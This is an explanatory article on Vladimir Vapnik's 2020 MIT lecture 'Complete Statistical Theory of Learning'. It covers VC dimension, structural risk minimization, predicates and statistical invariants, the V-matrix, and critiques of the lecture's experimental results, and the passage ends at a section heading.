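# Vladimir Vapnik's 2020 MIT lecture "Complete Statistical Theory of Learning"

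## The lecture and the learning theory it starts from

Vladimir Vapnik gave the lecture *Complete Statistical Theory of Learning*, on the mathematics of machine learning, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in January 2020. He argues that there are only two ways to learn a general rule from a limited set of examples, and that existing methods use just one. He calls that one "brute force" because it improves only with more data. The other, which he considers the intelligent one, is to choose a few abstract functions, which he calls predicates, and keep only the candidate rules that agree with the data on each of them.

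The lecture was part of a series on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, hosted by the MIT researcher Lex Fridman. Fridman's own lecture, introduced in insideHPC's *Deep Learning State of the Art in 2020* (2020), surveyed the field's recent advances, so Vapnik was speaking as a dissenter. Fridman published the video, which runs for about 80 minutes, on 15 February 2020, a day after a podcast conversation with Vapnik on the same themes. Part 1, only seven minutes long, reviews the theory that Vapnik helped to found in the 1960s. The remaining parts cover the quantity a learning method should minimize (Part 2), the choice of candidate functions (Part 3), exact solutions for one convenient family of functions (Part 4), an adaptation to neural networks (Part 5) and examples of predicates (Part 6). The lecture is followed by three minutes of questions on overfitting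 and language.

Vapnik was born in the Soviet Union in December 1936 and joined the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow in the early 1960s. In the BBVA Foundation's profile *Vladimir Vapnik*, he recalls that the work began with a small practical problem from prospecting, how to tell oil from water in geological observations. He and his colleague Alexey Chervonenkis developed a method of pattern recognition and then, in 1968, a general result on when frequencies in a sample approach the true probabilities, according to the Institute's *Vladimir N. Vapnik*. In 1990 he moved to AT&T Bell Laboratories in the United States, where he and his colleagues developed the support vector machine (SVM). Vapnik wrote in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (1999) that the SVM turned a purely theoretical subject into a source of practical algorithms. He has been a professor at Columbia University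 since 2003. In 2014 he joined Facebook AI Research, a laboratory with a strong interest in neural networks, according to Columbia's *Vladimir Vapnik awarded the IEEE John von Neumann Medal* (2016).

Most of the lecture's material was about two years old. Vapnik had presented it at New York University on 4 May 2018, in a talk that NYU Tandon's *Rethinking Statistical Learning Theory* describes as about the interaction of teacher and student. According to NYU Tandon's *Prestigious AI Series Wraps up with Lecture by the Father of Machine Learning*, he quoted a Japanese proverb that one day with a great teacher is better than a thousand days of diligent study, and called the classical way of posing the learning problem "too primitive". His journal article with Rauf Izmailov, *Rethinking statistical learning theory* (2019), went online in July 2018. Vapnik spoke at MIT that September, and in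 the abstract of that talk, *Learning Using Statistical Invariants* (2018), he already offered the theory as a mathematical alternative to the deep learning "heuristic", a procedure that people use because it works, without a theory of why.

The lecture takes its main title from *Complete statistical theory of learning* (2019), an article Vapnik submitted to a Russian control-theory journal in July 2018. In it he divides learning into two selection problems: using the data to select a suitable subset of functions from a very wide set, and finding a good approximation within that subset. Classical theory, he writes, treats only the second. Vapnik and Izmailov (2020) explain the word "complete" in a September conference paper that has the lecture's full title. They count exactly two modes in which approximations can converge to a target in a Hilbert space, the kind of function space they work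 in, and their theory uses both.

### The classification problem

Throughout the lecture, the task is to sort objects into two classes. Each object has a list of measurements $x$, such as a patient's glucose level and body-mass index, and a label $y$, which is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not. Vapnik titles his slide on the origin of such data "God plays dice". Nature draws $x$ at random from a distribution $P(x)$, then sets the label to 1 with probability $P(y=1|x)$, which is called the conditional probability function. If seven in ten patients with certain readings have diabetes, the function's value at those readings is 0.7. The best guess for such a patient is "diabetes", which is wrong three times in ten, and no method can do better from these readings. In general, the rule with the fewest errors assigns class 1 wherever the function exceeds 0.5, so knowing the function is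 enough to solve the problem.

Nobody knows it, and a learning method has only $\ell$ examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_\ell,y_\ell)$, drawn independently from the same source. From some set of functions the method picks one, $f$. A loss $L(y,f(x))$ measures how bad each prediction is; in the simplest case it is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. Two averages of this loss matter:

$$R_{\text{emp}}(f)=\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}L(y_i,f(x_i)),\qquad R(f)=\int L(y,f(x))\,dP(x,y).$$

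$R_{\text{emp}}$ is the training error, the average loss on the training examples. $R$ is the expected loss on a new example from the same source. In practice people estimate $R$ with the test error, the average loss on examples kept out of training, so we also call $R$ the test error here.

The lecture returns repeatedly to two kinds of learning method, neural networks and SVMs. A neural network is a function built from layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the training error. An SVM has a single layer, and its output is a weighted sum $\sum_i a_iK(x_i,x)$, where the kernel $K$ measures how similar a new object $x$ is to each training point $x_i$. Training an SVM means finding the weights that best fit the labels while keeping the overall size of the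 function within a bound.

### VC dimension

By the law of large numbers, the training error of a function fixed in advance approaches its test error as the number of examples grows. That law isn't enough for a method that picks the function with the lowest training error, because the method chooses after seeing the examples and may pick a function that fits them by chance. Suppose 1,024 people each write down a different sequence of guesses for ten coin tosses. One of them will get all ten right, but that person still has only an even chance on the eleventh. Vapnik and Chervonenkis therefore needed what Vapnik calls a uniform law of large numbers, under which training error approaches test error for all the functions in the set at once.

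Whether such a law holds depends on how varied the set of rules is. Vapnik and Chervonenkis measure this with the VC dimension, named after their initials. A set of classification rules shatters a group of points if, for every way of dividing the points into two classes, some rule in the set produces exactly that division. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the set can shatter. If the set can shatter some group of every size, its VC dimension is infinite.

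The standard example is a straight line in the plane, with one class on each side. Three points that form a triangle can be divided into two classes in eight ways, and a line can produce all of them. No set of four points allows this. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate it from them. If the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. (If three or more points lie on a common line, no line can separate a middle one from the points on either side of it.) The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3, and that of flat boundaries in a space of $n$ dimensions is $n+1$. These values equal the number of adjustable parameters, but this isn't true in general. The functions $\sin(ax)$ have only one parameter, $a$, but with a large enough $a$ they can produce any division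 of suitably placed points, so their VC dimension is infinite.

The central result of Part 1 is that one can minimize test error from data "if and only if" the VC dimension of the set of functions is finite. This result concerns guarantees that hold for every distribution of the data, as a worst case shows. Suppose the VC dimension is infinite and there are 1,000 examples. Then there are 2,000 points that the set shatters, meaning that for every way of labelling them, some function in the set matches all the labels. The distribution may give these points equal probability and exclude all others. The examples then cover at most half of the points, and every combination of labels remains possible for the rest. For any method, there is a labelling on which it will on average get at least half of the uncovered points wrong, giving a test error of at least a quarter, even though some function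 in the set makes no errors.

Real data can be easier to learn from than this worst case. If only fifty different values of $x$ ever occur, a sensible method will learn the labels of all but the rarest from a few thousand examples, however rich the set of functions. A method that uses a set of infinite VC dimension can therefore succeed on a given problem, but it has no advance guarantee that covers every problem.

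### The bound on test error

For a finite VC dimension $h$, Vapnik gives a bound that holds with probability $1-\eta$ for all functions in the set simultaneously:

$$R(f)\le R_{\text{emp}}(f)+\sqrt{e^2+4e\,R_{\text{emp}}(f)},\qquad e=O\!\left(\frac{h-\ln\eta}{\ell}\right).$$

The first term is the training error, which anyone can compute. The square root is an allowance for the gap between training and test error, and its size depends on $e$, roughly the ratio of the VC dimension to the number of examples. The quantity $-\ln\eta$ accounts for the confidence level and grows slowly, from about 3 at 95% certainty to about 7 at 99.9%. When the training error is zero, the bound reduces to $e$ and shrinks in proportion to $1/\ell$. When the training error is well above $e$, the allowance is close to $2\sqrt{e\,R_{\text{emp}}}$, and halving it takes four times as many examples.

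Because the bound covers every distribution, it can be far above the true error for any particular one. The slide's notation also omits constants, and textbook versions of $e$ contain a further factor that grows with the logarithm of $\ell/h$. The formula is therefore more useful for showing what affects the gap than for predicting the error rate.

### Structural risk minimization

A richer set of functions contains one that fits the examples more closely, but its larger $h$ requires a larger allowance. To balance the two terms, Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed structural risk minimization. This method arranges the functions in advance into nested subsets of growing VC dimension, $h_1\le h_2\le\cdots$, finds the function with the lowest training error in each subset, and keeps the one with the smallest bound. The full set may have infinite VC dimension, as long as each subset's is finite.

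Polynomials in one variable illustrate the procedure. A polynomial of degree $d$ changes sign at most $d$ times, so the set of such polynomials has VC dimension $d+1$ when used to classify points on a line. Suppose there are 100 examples, $\eta$ is 0.05, and the hidden constant in $e$ is 1. The training errors below, for the best polynomial of each of three degrees, are invented for illustration.

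| Degree | VC dimension | Training error | $e$ | Bound on test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20% | 0.05 | 41% |
| 4 | 5 | 5% | 0.08 | 20% |
| 29 | 30 | 0% | 0.33 | 33% |

The polynomial of degree 29 makes no mistakes on the examples and still loses to the one of degree 4.

Degree is only one way to order functions. For linear rules in $n$ dimensions, which assign class 1 when $x^Tw\ge 0$, Vapnik states a second theorem: if $\|x\|^2\le 1$ and $\|w\|^2\le C$, then the VC dimension $h$ satisfies $h\le\min(C,n)+1$. He concludes that the VC dimension can be smaller than the dimension of the space. With a million measurements per object and $C=50$, for example, the VC dimension is at most 51. A machine-made transcript of the talk has "maximum" instead of "minimum", but the slide shows the minimum, and only the minimum supports Vapnik's conclusion.

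The slide leaves out a condition. Without it, any linear rule could meet the limit on the length of $w$, because shrinking $w$ doesn't change the classifications. In the usual form of the theorem, $x^Tw$ must also be at least 1 in absolute value at every point to be classified, which keeps the points at least $1/\sqrt{C}$ from the boundary. With that condition, $C$ controls capacity independently of the number of measurements. The SVM applies this idea by bounding the size of its solution, and Vapnik relies on it again for the new method.

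### Four open questions

Part 1 ends with four questions that this theory does not answer. One is how to choose the loss. The bound holds for any loss, within broad limits, and gives no reason to prefer one. Counting errors is the natural choice, but the count stays flat under small changes to $f$ and then jumps, so it cannot guide methods that improve a function in small steps. Most people minimize squared error instead, and Vapnik thinks they can do better.

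Vapnik then asks how to select the admissible set, the functions a method can choose from. His own VC theory takes this set as given, but he says, "Maybe this is a stupid set of function." The theory's guarantees compare a solution only with other functions in the set. If all of them are far from the conditional probability function, a method can meet the theory's requirements and find the best function in the set, yet still approximate the conditional probability poorly.

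The remaining questions are how to construct the structure on the admissible set and how to carry out the minimization. Structural risk minimization works with any nested subsets fixed in advance, but a poor choice puts the good functions in the large subsets, where the allowance is high. The minimization may also be impractical, because even for linear rules, finding the one with the fewest training errors is in general computationally intractable.

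The statistician Cosma Shalizi had noticed some of these gaps when he reviewed one of Vapnik's books. He admired it as an account of statistical inference but thought Vapnik was wrong to call it a summary of learning theory, because it left out computational tractability and the choice of admissible hypotheses. In the lecture, Vapnik offers answers to all four questions, but only for classification. He gives most weight to the choice of the admissible set, which he makes using predicates.

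## How predicates and invariants narrow the choice of functions

To choose the admissible set, Vapnik uses a kind of convergence that he thinks machine learning has ignored. He works in a Hilbert space, here the space $L_2$ of functions whose squares have a finite average. Such a space has an inner product, $\int f(x)g(x)\,d\mu(x)$, which extends the dot product of two vectors to functions, and $\mu$ sets how much weight each region of inputs gets. Let $f_\ell$ be the function that a method finds from $\ell$ examples, and $f_0$ the conditional probability function. Strong convergence means that the average squared difference between them goes to zero:

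$$\lim_{\ell\to\infty}\int (f_\ell(x)-f_0(x))^2\,d\mu(x)=0.$$

Weak convergence means that the inner product of $f_\ell$ with any fixed function $\varphi$ goes to that of $f_0$ with the same $\varphi$:

$$\lim_{\ell\to\infty}\int f_\ell(x)\varphi(x)\,d\mu(x)=\int f_0(x)\varphi(x)\,d\mu(x)\quad\text{for all }\varphi\in L_2.$$

Strong convergence always implies weak convergence. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared gap between the inner products of $f_\ell$ and $f_0$ with $\varphi$ is at most $\int(f_\ell-f_0)^2d\mu$ times $\int\varphi^2d\mu$, so it goes to zero when the first integral does. Weak convergence does not always imply strong convergence. For example, on the interval from 0 to $2\pi$, the functions $0.5+0.5\sin(\ell x)$ oscillate faster as $\ell$ grows, and their inner products with any fixed $\varphi$ approach those of the constant 0.5. They converge weakly to 0.5, but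 their average squared distance from it stays at 1/8. Weak convergence does imply strong convergence if all the approximations belong to a compact set, a condition that roughly rules out ever faster oscillation. Vapnik concludes that the two modes are "in some sense" equivalent.

### From all functions to a few predicates

Nobody can check agreement for every $\varphi$ in $L_2$. Vapnik instead picks $m$ of them, $\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_m$, which he calls predicates, and defines the admissible set as the functions $f$ that satisfy

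$$\int\varphi_k(x)f(x)\,dP(x)=\int\varphi_k(x)\,dP(y=1,x),\qquad k=1,\dots,m.$$

The conditional probability function meets this condition for any predicate. The distributions are unknown, so he replaces both integrals with averages over the training data:

$$\frac1\ell\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}\varphi_k(x_i)f(x_i)=\frac1\ell\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}y_i\varphi_k(x_i).$$

These equalities are the statistical invariants. If $Y$ is the column of labels, $F$ is the column of predictions and $\Phi_k$ is the column of values of $\varphi_k$ at the training points, each invariant is $\Phi_k^TF=\Phi_k^TY$. The predicate $\varphi(x)=1$ requires the predicted probabilities to add up to the number of training examples in class 1. If that invariant holds, the predicate $\varphi(x)=x$ requires the predicted centre of mass of class 1 to match the actual one.

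Vapnik explains the idea with the duck test, the proverb that an animal that looks, swims and quacks like a duck is probably a duck. These three traits are the predicates, and the admissible functions are those that match the real ducks on all three. He adds that one could also ask whether an animal plays chess or sings opera like a duck, and that the intelligent part of learning is to avoid such predicates. The analogy is loose because an invariant concerns totals, so a function can satisfy it while misjudging individual animals, as long as the errors cancel.

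A small example shows both the narrowing and the cancelling. It has four points, $x=0,1,2,3$, with labels 0, 1, 0, 1, and two sets of predictions to compare.

| Predicate | Total with the labels | Total with 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | Total with 0.5 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $x$ | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| $x^2$ | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| $x^3$ | 28 | 26.8 | 18 |

The constant 0.5 matches the number of ones but fails the invariant for $x$, because the ones lie further to the right than it predicts. The predictions that satisfy the invariants for $1$, $x$ and $x^2$ are exactly those of the form $t,\;1-3t,\;3t,\;1-t$. Setting $t=0.2$ gives the rising predictions, $t=0$ gives the labels, and $t=1/3$ gives 1/3, 0, 1, 2/3. This last set satisfies all three invariants even though, at the two middle points, it predicts 0 where the label is 1 and 1 where the label is 0.

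### More predicates and overfitting

A listener asked Vapnik whether using too many predicates might cause overfitting, where a solution fits the noise in the training data. Vapnik answered that overfitting happens because the set of functions is too big for the data, and that each predicate makes the set smaller: "the more predicate, the less overfitting happen." He said that with infinitely many predicates, only the desired function is left.

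That is true of the invariants written with the true distribution, but not of the ones a method can compute. In the example, the total for $x^3$ is $28-6t$, so adding $x^3$ as a fourth predicate forces $t=0$ and leaves only the labels. The same happens for any data set with as many independent predicates as training points, because the equations $\Phi_k^TF=\Phi_k^TY$ then have only one solution, $F=Y$. If the true probability at each of the four points was 0.5 and the labels came from coin tosses, the method returns the outcomes of the tosses instead of 0.5.

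Even a single exact invariant can exclude the true conditional probability function. Suppose 100 patients each have a 0.7 probability of diabetes. For the predicate $\varphi=1$, the true function gives a total of 70, but fewer than one sample in ten contains exactly 70 cases. In all other samples, the true function does not satisfy the invariant.

Vapnik's argument relies on VC dimension, but the bound on test error from Part 1 doesn't apply here, because it covers sets of functions fixed before anyone sees the labels, and the invariants use the labels to narrow the set. For example, the four invariants above leave exactly one polynomial of degree three or less. A set with one function has VC dimension zero, and this function makes no training errors, so the bound, if it applied, would take its lowest possible value for four examples. Invariants also don't always reduce the VC dimension.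 If the initial set is all continuous functions, no number of invariants restricts their values away from the training points, so the VC dimension remains infinite.

The procedure in Vapnik and Izmailov's 2019 journal article is more cautious than the answer. It adds an invariant only if the current solution violates it by more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 5% of the label total, for instance, the rising predictions would pass on $x^3$, where they miss by about 4%, so the method would never impose the invariant that forces it to copy the labels. The constant 0.5 misses by 25% on $x$, so the method would add that invariant. The tolerance prevents small violations from adding invariants, but anyone who tries hundreds of irrelevant predicates will still find a few that the current solution clearly violates by chance.

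The statistician Deep Mukhopadhyay limits the number of constraints to guard against overfitting. He works with maximum-entropy modelling, which looks for the most spread-out probability distribution that matches certain averages in the data. *A Maximum Entropy Copula Model for Mixed Data* (Mukhopadhyay, 2022) ranks the candidate averages by size, applies a penalty for each one kept, and discards the rest. Mukhopadhyay also identifies Vapnik's predicates with what statisticians call sufficient statistics functions, and the invariants with moment constraints, which require a model to reproduce given averages. On this reading, the invariants are a familiar tool that Vapnik combines with squared error instead of the entropy Mukhopadhyay uses. Mukhopadhyay notes that he and two colleagues had already asked in 2012 how to search for informative constraints, the question Vapnik leaves open.

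### Predicates and features

Vapnik insists that predicates are very different from features, the quantities a function takes as inputs. Adding a feature gives the function more ways to vary, so the VC dimension rises, while adding a predicate removes functions from the set. The contrast is real as a description of the two sets, but ordinary least squares already ties them together. Suppose we fit a line $f(x)=\alpha+\beta x$ by minimizing $\sum_i(y_i-\alpha-\beta x_i)^2$. At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are zero, which gives

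$$\sum_i(y_i-f(x_i))=0,\qquad \sum_i x_i(y_i-f(x_i))=0.$$

These are the invariants for $1$ and $x$. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), a paper on shortening benchmarks, proves the general result, which is an algebraic identity that holds for any data. The rising predictions in the example are the least-squares line, $0.2+0.2x$. Adding $x^2$ as a feature doesn't change them, but then adding $x^3$ lets the curve pass through all four labels. Four features and four predicates therefore give the same overfitted answer, even though adding features enlarges the set of functions and adding predicates shrinks it.

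Imposing the identities above as invariants still makes a difference for methods that bound the size of the solution, as the SVM does. The bound pulls the solution away from the least-squares fit, so the identities generally no longer hold unless they are imposed.

Researchers in algorithmic fairness study nearly the same condition under the name multiaccuracy. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, define a predictor $p$ as multiaccurate for a class of functions $\mathcal C$ if

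$$\max_{c\in\mathcal C}\left|\mathbf E[c(x)(y-p(x))]\right|\le\tau.$$

When $\tau=0$, this is Vapnik's condition under the true distribution, with $c$ as the predicate. A positive $\tau$ is a tolerance. In the fairness setting, $c$ is often 1 for members of some group and 0 for everyone else, so the average prediction for the group must match the group's actual rate. Complexity theorists had used an equivalent condition in 2009.

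This literature also shows limits on what invariants can achieve. Casacuberta and colleagues find multiaccuracy "rather weak" by itself. They construct a case in which some function in $\mathcal C$ has a correlation of 1/2 with the labels, but nothing computed from the multiaccurate predictor's output has any correlation with them. Adding calibration removes the problem. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the cases to which it assigns 0.7 belong to class 1. The predictions 1/3, 0, 1, 2/3 from the earlier example are not calibrated, since the point predicted at 0 has label 1. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) gives an example in which least squares and logistic regression are both multiaccurate for four groups, but within one group the predictions rise where the labels tend to fall.

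*Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (Kearns, Roth and Ryu, 2025) shows that a predictor that is exactly multiaccurate for a class has squared error no larger than that of the best function in the class if it also satisfies $\mathbf E[f(f-y)]=0$. This condition means that the product of the prediction and its error averages to zero. Like the rule of Vapnik and Izmailov, the paper's algorithm for general classes finds the function most correlated with the current errors and adds it only if the correlation exceeds a threshold. Unlike that rule, it adds the function as a feature and then fits least squares again.

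### The V-matrix

The invariants say which functions are admissible, and a method still needs a criterion for choosing among them. Most methods use squared error, to which Vapnik objects on the basis of this expansion:

$$\int(y-f)^2dP=\int(y-f_0)^2dP+\int(f_0-f)^2dP+2\int(y-f_0)(f_0-f)\,dP.$$

The first integral on the right doesn't depend on $f$. A method should minimize the second, but least squares minimizes the sum of the second and third. Vapnik thinks the third, the cross term, slows convergence. As written, though, the cross term is exactly zero for any $f$, because $f_0(x)$ is the average label at $x$, so $y-f_0(x)$ averages to zero at every $x$. His objection applies only to finite samples. If ten patients have identical readings and a true diabetes probability of 0.7, but eight have the disease, the cross term moves the least-squares estimate from 0.7 to 0.8. For a fixed $f$, the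 term typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt\ell$.

Vapnik's alternative is to treat the conditional probability as the solution of an equation. By the definition of conditional probability, $P(y=1|x)\,p(x)=p(y=1,x)$, where $p$ denotes a density. Multiplying both sides by a function $G(x-x')$, such as a bell-shaped curve, and integrating gives

$$\int G(x-x')f(x')\,dP(x')=\int G(x-x')\,dP(y=1,x').$$

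He then replaces the unknown distributions with the training data:

$$\frac1\ell\sum_iG(x-x_i)f(x_i)=\frac1\ell\sum_iy_iG(x-x_i).$$

Replacing $f(x_i)$ with $f(x)$ here would give the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a classical method that averages the labels of nearby points, and Vapnik describes that method as the solution of a "corrupted" equation. In general no function in the chosen set satisfies the correct equation at every $x$, so he minimizes the squared difference between its two sides, integrated over $x$. Up to a constant factor, the result is

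$$\sum_{i,j}(y_i-f(x_i))(y_j-f(x_j))\,v(x_i,x_j),\qquad v(x_i,x_j)=\int G(x-x_i)G(x-x_j)\,d\mu(x).$$

The numbers $v(x_i,x_j)$ form the V-matrix, and the criterion becomes $(Y-F)^TV(Y-F)$. Replacing $V$ with the identity matrix gives least squares. *V-Matrix Method of Solving Statistical Inference Problems* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) introduced the matrix to capture the geometry of the data, which classical methods ignore. Suppose two neighbouring points have $v(x_1,x_1)=v(x_2,x_2)=1$ and $v(x_1,x_2)=0.9$. If the predictions are 0.3 too low at both points, the V-weighted error is 0.342. If one is 0.3 too low and the other 0.3 too high, it is 0.018. Least squares gives 0.18 in both cases. The V-matrix thus penalizes errors that look like noise much less than a prediction that is wrong over a whole neighbourhood.

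The V-matrix doesn't remove the cross term. For the ten patients with identical readings, all the entries of $V$ are equal, and the V-weighted error is also lowest at 0.8. Any gain comes from pooling the errors at nearby but different points. Vapnik calls the V-matrix a small improvement and the invariants the important part.

The two parts are also more alike than his presentation suggests. When $\mu$ is estimated from the training data, $v(x_i,x_j)=\frac1\ell\sum_sG(x_s-x_i)G(x_s-x_j)$. Minimizing the V-weighted error then means minimizing the average squared violation of $\ell$ invariants, one for each bell-shaped predicate centred on a training point.

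### The full problem and its solution

Vapnik's complete learning problem combines these pieces. From a given set of functions, find the one that minimizes

$$(Y-F)^TV(Y-F)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Phi_k^TF=\Phi_k^TY,\;k=1,\dots,m,\quad\text{and}\quad\|f\|^2\le C.$$

The norm bound is necessary because the integral equation is ill-posed, so tiny changes in the data can produce large changes in the solution. The bound also controls the VC dimension, which provides the structure that structural risk minimization requires.

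Vapnik solves the problem exactly for a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This is a space of functions built from a kernel $K(x,x')$, in which the inner product of $f$ with the kernel centred at $x$ returns the value $f(x)$. The norm $\|f\|$ is large for functions that vary sharply, at least for common kernels such as the Gaussian. An RKHS usually has infinitely many dimensions, but the representer theorem reduces the search to $\ell$ numbers: the best function has the form $f(x)=\sum_ia_iK(x_i,x)$, one term for each training point. If $A$ is the column of coefficients $a_i$ and $K$ also denotes the matrix of values $K(x_i,x_j)$, then $F=KA$ and $\|f\|^2=A^TKA$. The solution is

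$$A=A_V-\sum_{s=1}^m\mu_sA_s,\qquad A_V=(VK+\gamma I)^{-1}VY,\qquad A_s=(VK+\gamma I)^{-1}\Phi_s,$$

where $\gamma$ depends on $C$. The term $A_V$ is the solution without invariants, and each $A_s$ is a correction for one predicate. The weights $\mu_s$ follow from $m$ linear equations, which state that the corrected solution satisfies every invariant:

$$\sum_{s=1}^m\mu_sA_s^TK\Phi_k=(KA_V-Y)^T\Phi_k,\qquad k=1,\dots,m.$$

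Each predicate adds a correction function $A_s$ to the solution. The function doesn't depend on the labels, but its weight $\mu_s$ is fitted to them, as a feature's weight is in a linear model.

A closed-form solution can still require a lot of computation. The matrices have $\ell^2$ entries, or 3.6 billion for 60,000 examples. In *Learning using granularity statistical invariants for classification*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed a different kind of invariant because the original matrices require too much computation on large data sets. A very small $C$ can also conflict with the invariants and leave no solution.

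The approximate version avoids that conflict by penalizing violations of the invariants without forbidding them. It minimizes

$$(Y-F)^T(\hat\tau V+\tau P)(Y-F),\qquad P=\frac1m\sum_{s=1}^m\Phi_s\Phi_s^T,$$

where $\hat\tau$ and $\tau$ are weights that add up to 1. In an RKHS this too has a closed form, $A=(WK+\gamma I)^{-1}WY$ with $W=\hat\tau V+\tau P$. The scale of a predicate now matters. Multiplying $\varphi$ by 10 leaves an exact invariant unchanged but makes its penalty 100 times as large.

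Vapnik also builds a version of the SVM that penalizes absolute violations, and he uses it to argue that one "smart" predicate could replace most of the labelled data. With a single predicate and nearly all the weight on the invariants, the coefficients become $a_i=\delta\varphi(x_i)$ for some number $\delta$. A predicate that gives the optimal solution exists, but its values at the training points must be proportional to the optimal coefficients, so finding it requires knowing those coefficients up to a scale factor.

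For neural networks there is no closed form, and Vapnik uses the approximate version. Networks learn by backpropagation, which takes the errors at the output, $E=Y-F$, and works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight should change. His method changes one line. Instead of $E$, the algorithm propagates

$$\hat E=(\hat\tau V+\tau P)E.$$

With $V=I$ and the single predicate $\varphi=1$, every entry of $PE$ is the sum of all the errors. If the network's predictions are too low in total, each output gets an extra push upward. But networks usually train on small batches, so the matrix can link only examples in the same batch.

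### How complete the theory is

Vapnik infers from the two modes of convergence in a Hilbert space that there are only two ways to generalize from data, which is why he calls the theory "complete". But functions can also converge uniformly, meaning that the largest gap between them and their limit goes to zero, or almost everywhere, meaning that their values converge at all points except a set of probability zero. Vapnik himself uses uniform convergence to justify replacing the unknown distribution with the training data, which he calls the main inductive step in statistics. The VC theory in Part 1 also relies on it.

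His method doesn't guarantee weak convergence either. Weak convergence concerns every $\varphi$ in $L_2$, but for any finite list of predicates, some functions satisfy every invariant and are still far from the target. Adding to $f_0$ any function whose inner product with each predicate is zero leaves the invariants satisfied, just as adding multiples of 1, −3, 3, −1 to the labels in the example left three totals unchanged. To rule out all such functions, the list would have to grow without limit as the data accumulate, but slowly enough that the estimate doesn't fit the noise. Vapnik gives no rule for this growth in the lecture.

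Vapnik nevertheless concludes that the statistical part of learning theory is finished and that the only open question is how to choose the predicates. But his formulas also leave the user to choose the kernel $K$, the function $G$ and its width, the measure $\mu$, the bound $C$ and, in the approximate version, the weight $\tau$. Structural risk minimization gives a principle for setting $C$, but the lecture offers none for choosing the kernel, which determines what counts as a simple function before any predicate is introduced.

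## The experiments and the handwritten-digit challenge

Vapnik tests the method on an artificial problem with one measurement per object, on tables of medical and other data, and on images of handwritten digits. His 2019 journal article with Izmailov also contains the artificial problem and the tables, but some of its figures differ from those on the slides.

### An artificial problem

For the artificial problem, Vapnik started with 48 training points and made the task harder by taking 16 from one class and 32 from the other. He then repeated the test with 96 and 192 points. The slides show one figure per method, without a unit, and lower figures are better.

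| Method, as labelled on the slides | 48 points | 96 points | 192 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.3756 | 0.3212 | 0.1672 |
| V-matrix alone | 0.1432 | 0.1207 | 0.0689 |
| Invariants alone | 0.2166 | 0.1808 | 0.1072 |
| V-matrix and invariants | 0.1017 | 0.0778 | 0.0609 |

The V-matrix and the invariants together do better with 48 points than least squares does with 192. The article swaps the slides' figures for "V-matrix alone" and "invariants alone", which matters because Vapnik considers the invariants more important. If the slides are right, the V-matrix cuts the 48-point figure by 62% and the invariants cut it by only 42%. But in his spoken commentary, Vapnik calls the V-matrix result "a little bit better" and adds that the invariants do better. This matches the article, so the mistake is probably on the slides.

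### Medical and other data

On real data, Vapnik compares an SVM with a method that combines the V-matrix with invariants. The Diabetes task is to tell which patients have the disease, and the WPBC task is to predict whether breast cancer will return. MAGIC contains telescope signals from gamma rays and background radiation, and Bank Marketing records whether customers accepted an offer.

| Data set | Measurements | Training examples | SVM error | New method's error | Gain in points |
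|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 10 | 1,005 | 19.03% | 15.10% | 3.93 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 562 | 25.94% | 22.73% | 3.21 |
| WPBC | 33 | 134 | 25.48% | 23.02% | 2.46 |
| Bank Marketing | 16 | 445 | 12.06% | 10.58% | 1.48 |

The article covers eight data sets, and the lecture leaves out the four with the smallest gains, so anyone who sees only the lecture will overestimate the typical gain. On Sonar, one of those four, the task is to tell metal from rock by its echo, and the error falls only from 12.48% to 12.40%.

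The SVM's error on Diabetes is 25.94% on the slides but 30.94% in the article. Vapnik's results for different amounts of training data suggest that the slides are right.

| Data set | Training examples | SVM error | New method's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 71 | 28.42% | 27.52% |
| Diabetes | 151 | 26.97% | 24.56% |
| Diabetes | 304 | 26.35% | 23.78% |
| Diabetes | 612 | 25.43% | 22.60% |
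| MAGIC | 242 | 20.51% | 17.35% |
| MAGIC | 491 | 20.93% | 15.91% |
| MAGIC | 955 | 18.89% | 15.19% |
| MAGIC | 1,903 | 18.03% | 14.25% |

The article's figure of 30.94% for the SVM's error with 562 patients is probably a misprint for 25.94%. An error of 30.94% would be worse than the SVM's result with only 71 patients, while 25.94% falls between its results with 304 and 612. The gain on Diabetes is therefore probably about 3 points instead of 8.

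Vapnik and Izmailov claim in the abstract of their 2020 conference paper that their methods need fewer examples than standard ones to reach the same performance. The figures above support this claim. On Diabetes, the new method does better with 151 patients than the SVM with 612, and on MAGIC it does better with 242 examples than the SVM with 1,903.

On Diabetes, the advantage over the SVM grows from 0.9 points with 71 patients to 2.8 points with 612. On MAGIC, it is 3.2 points with the fewest examples and 3.8 with the most. If the invariants were making up for missing data, one would expect the advantage to shrink as the data accumulate. The same pattern could arise if the SVM's kernel or settings suited these data sets poorly. The comparison also introduces the V-matrix and the invariants together, so it can't show how much each contributes.

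The test sets are small as well. Training on 562 of the 768 patients in Diabetes leaves 206 for testing, so a gain of 3.2 points amounts to about seven patients. With an error rate near 23%, the random choice of test patients produces a standard error of about 2.9 points. Vapnik apparently averaged over several random splits, since 22.73% of 206 is not a whole number of patients. Averaging reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it, because every split reuses the same 768 people.

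### The Diabetes box

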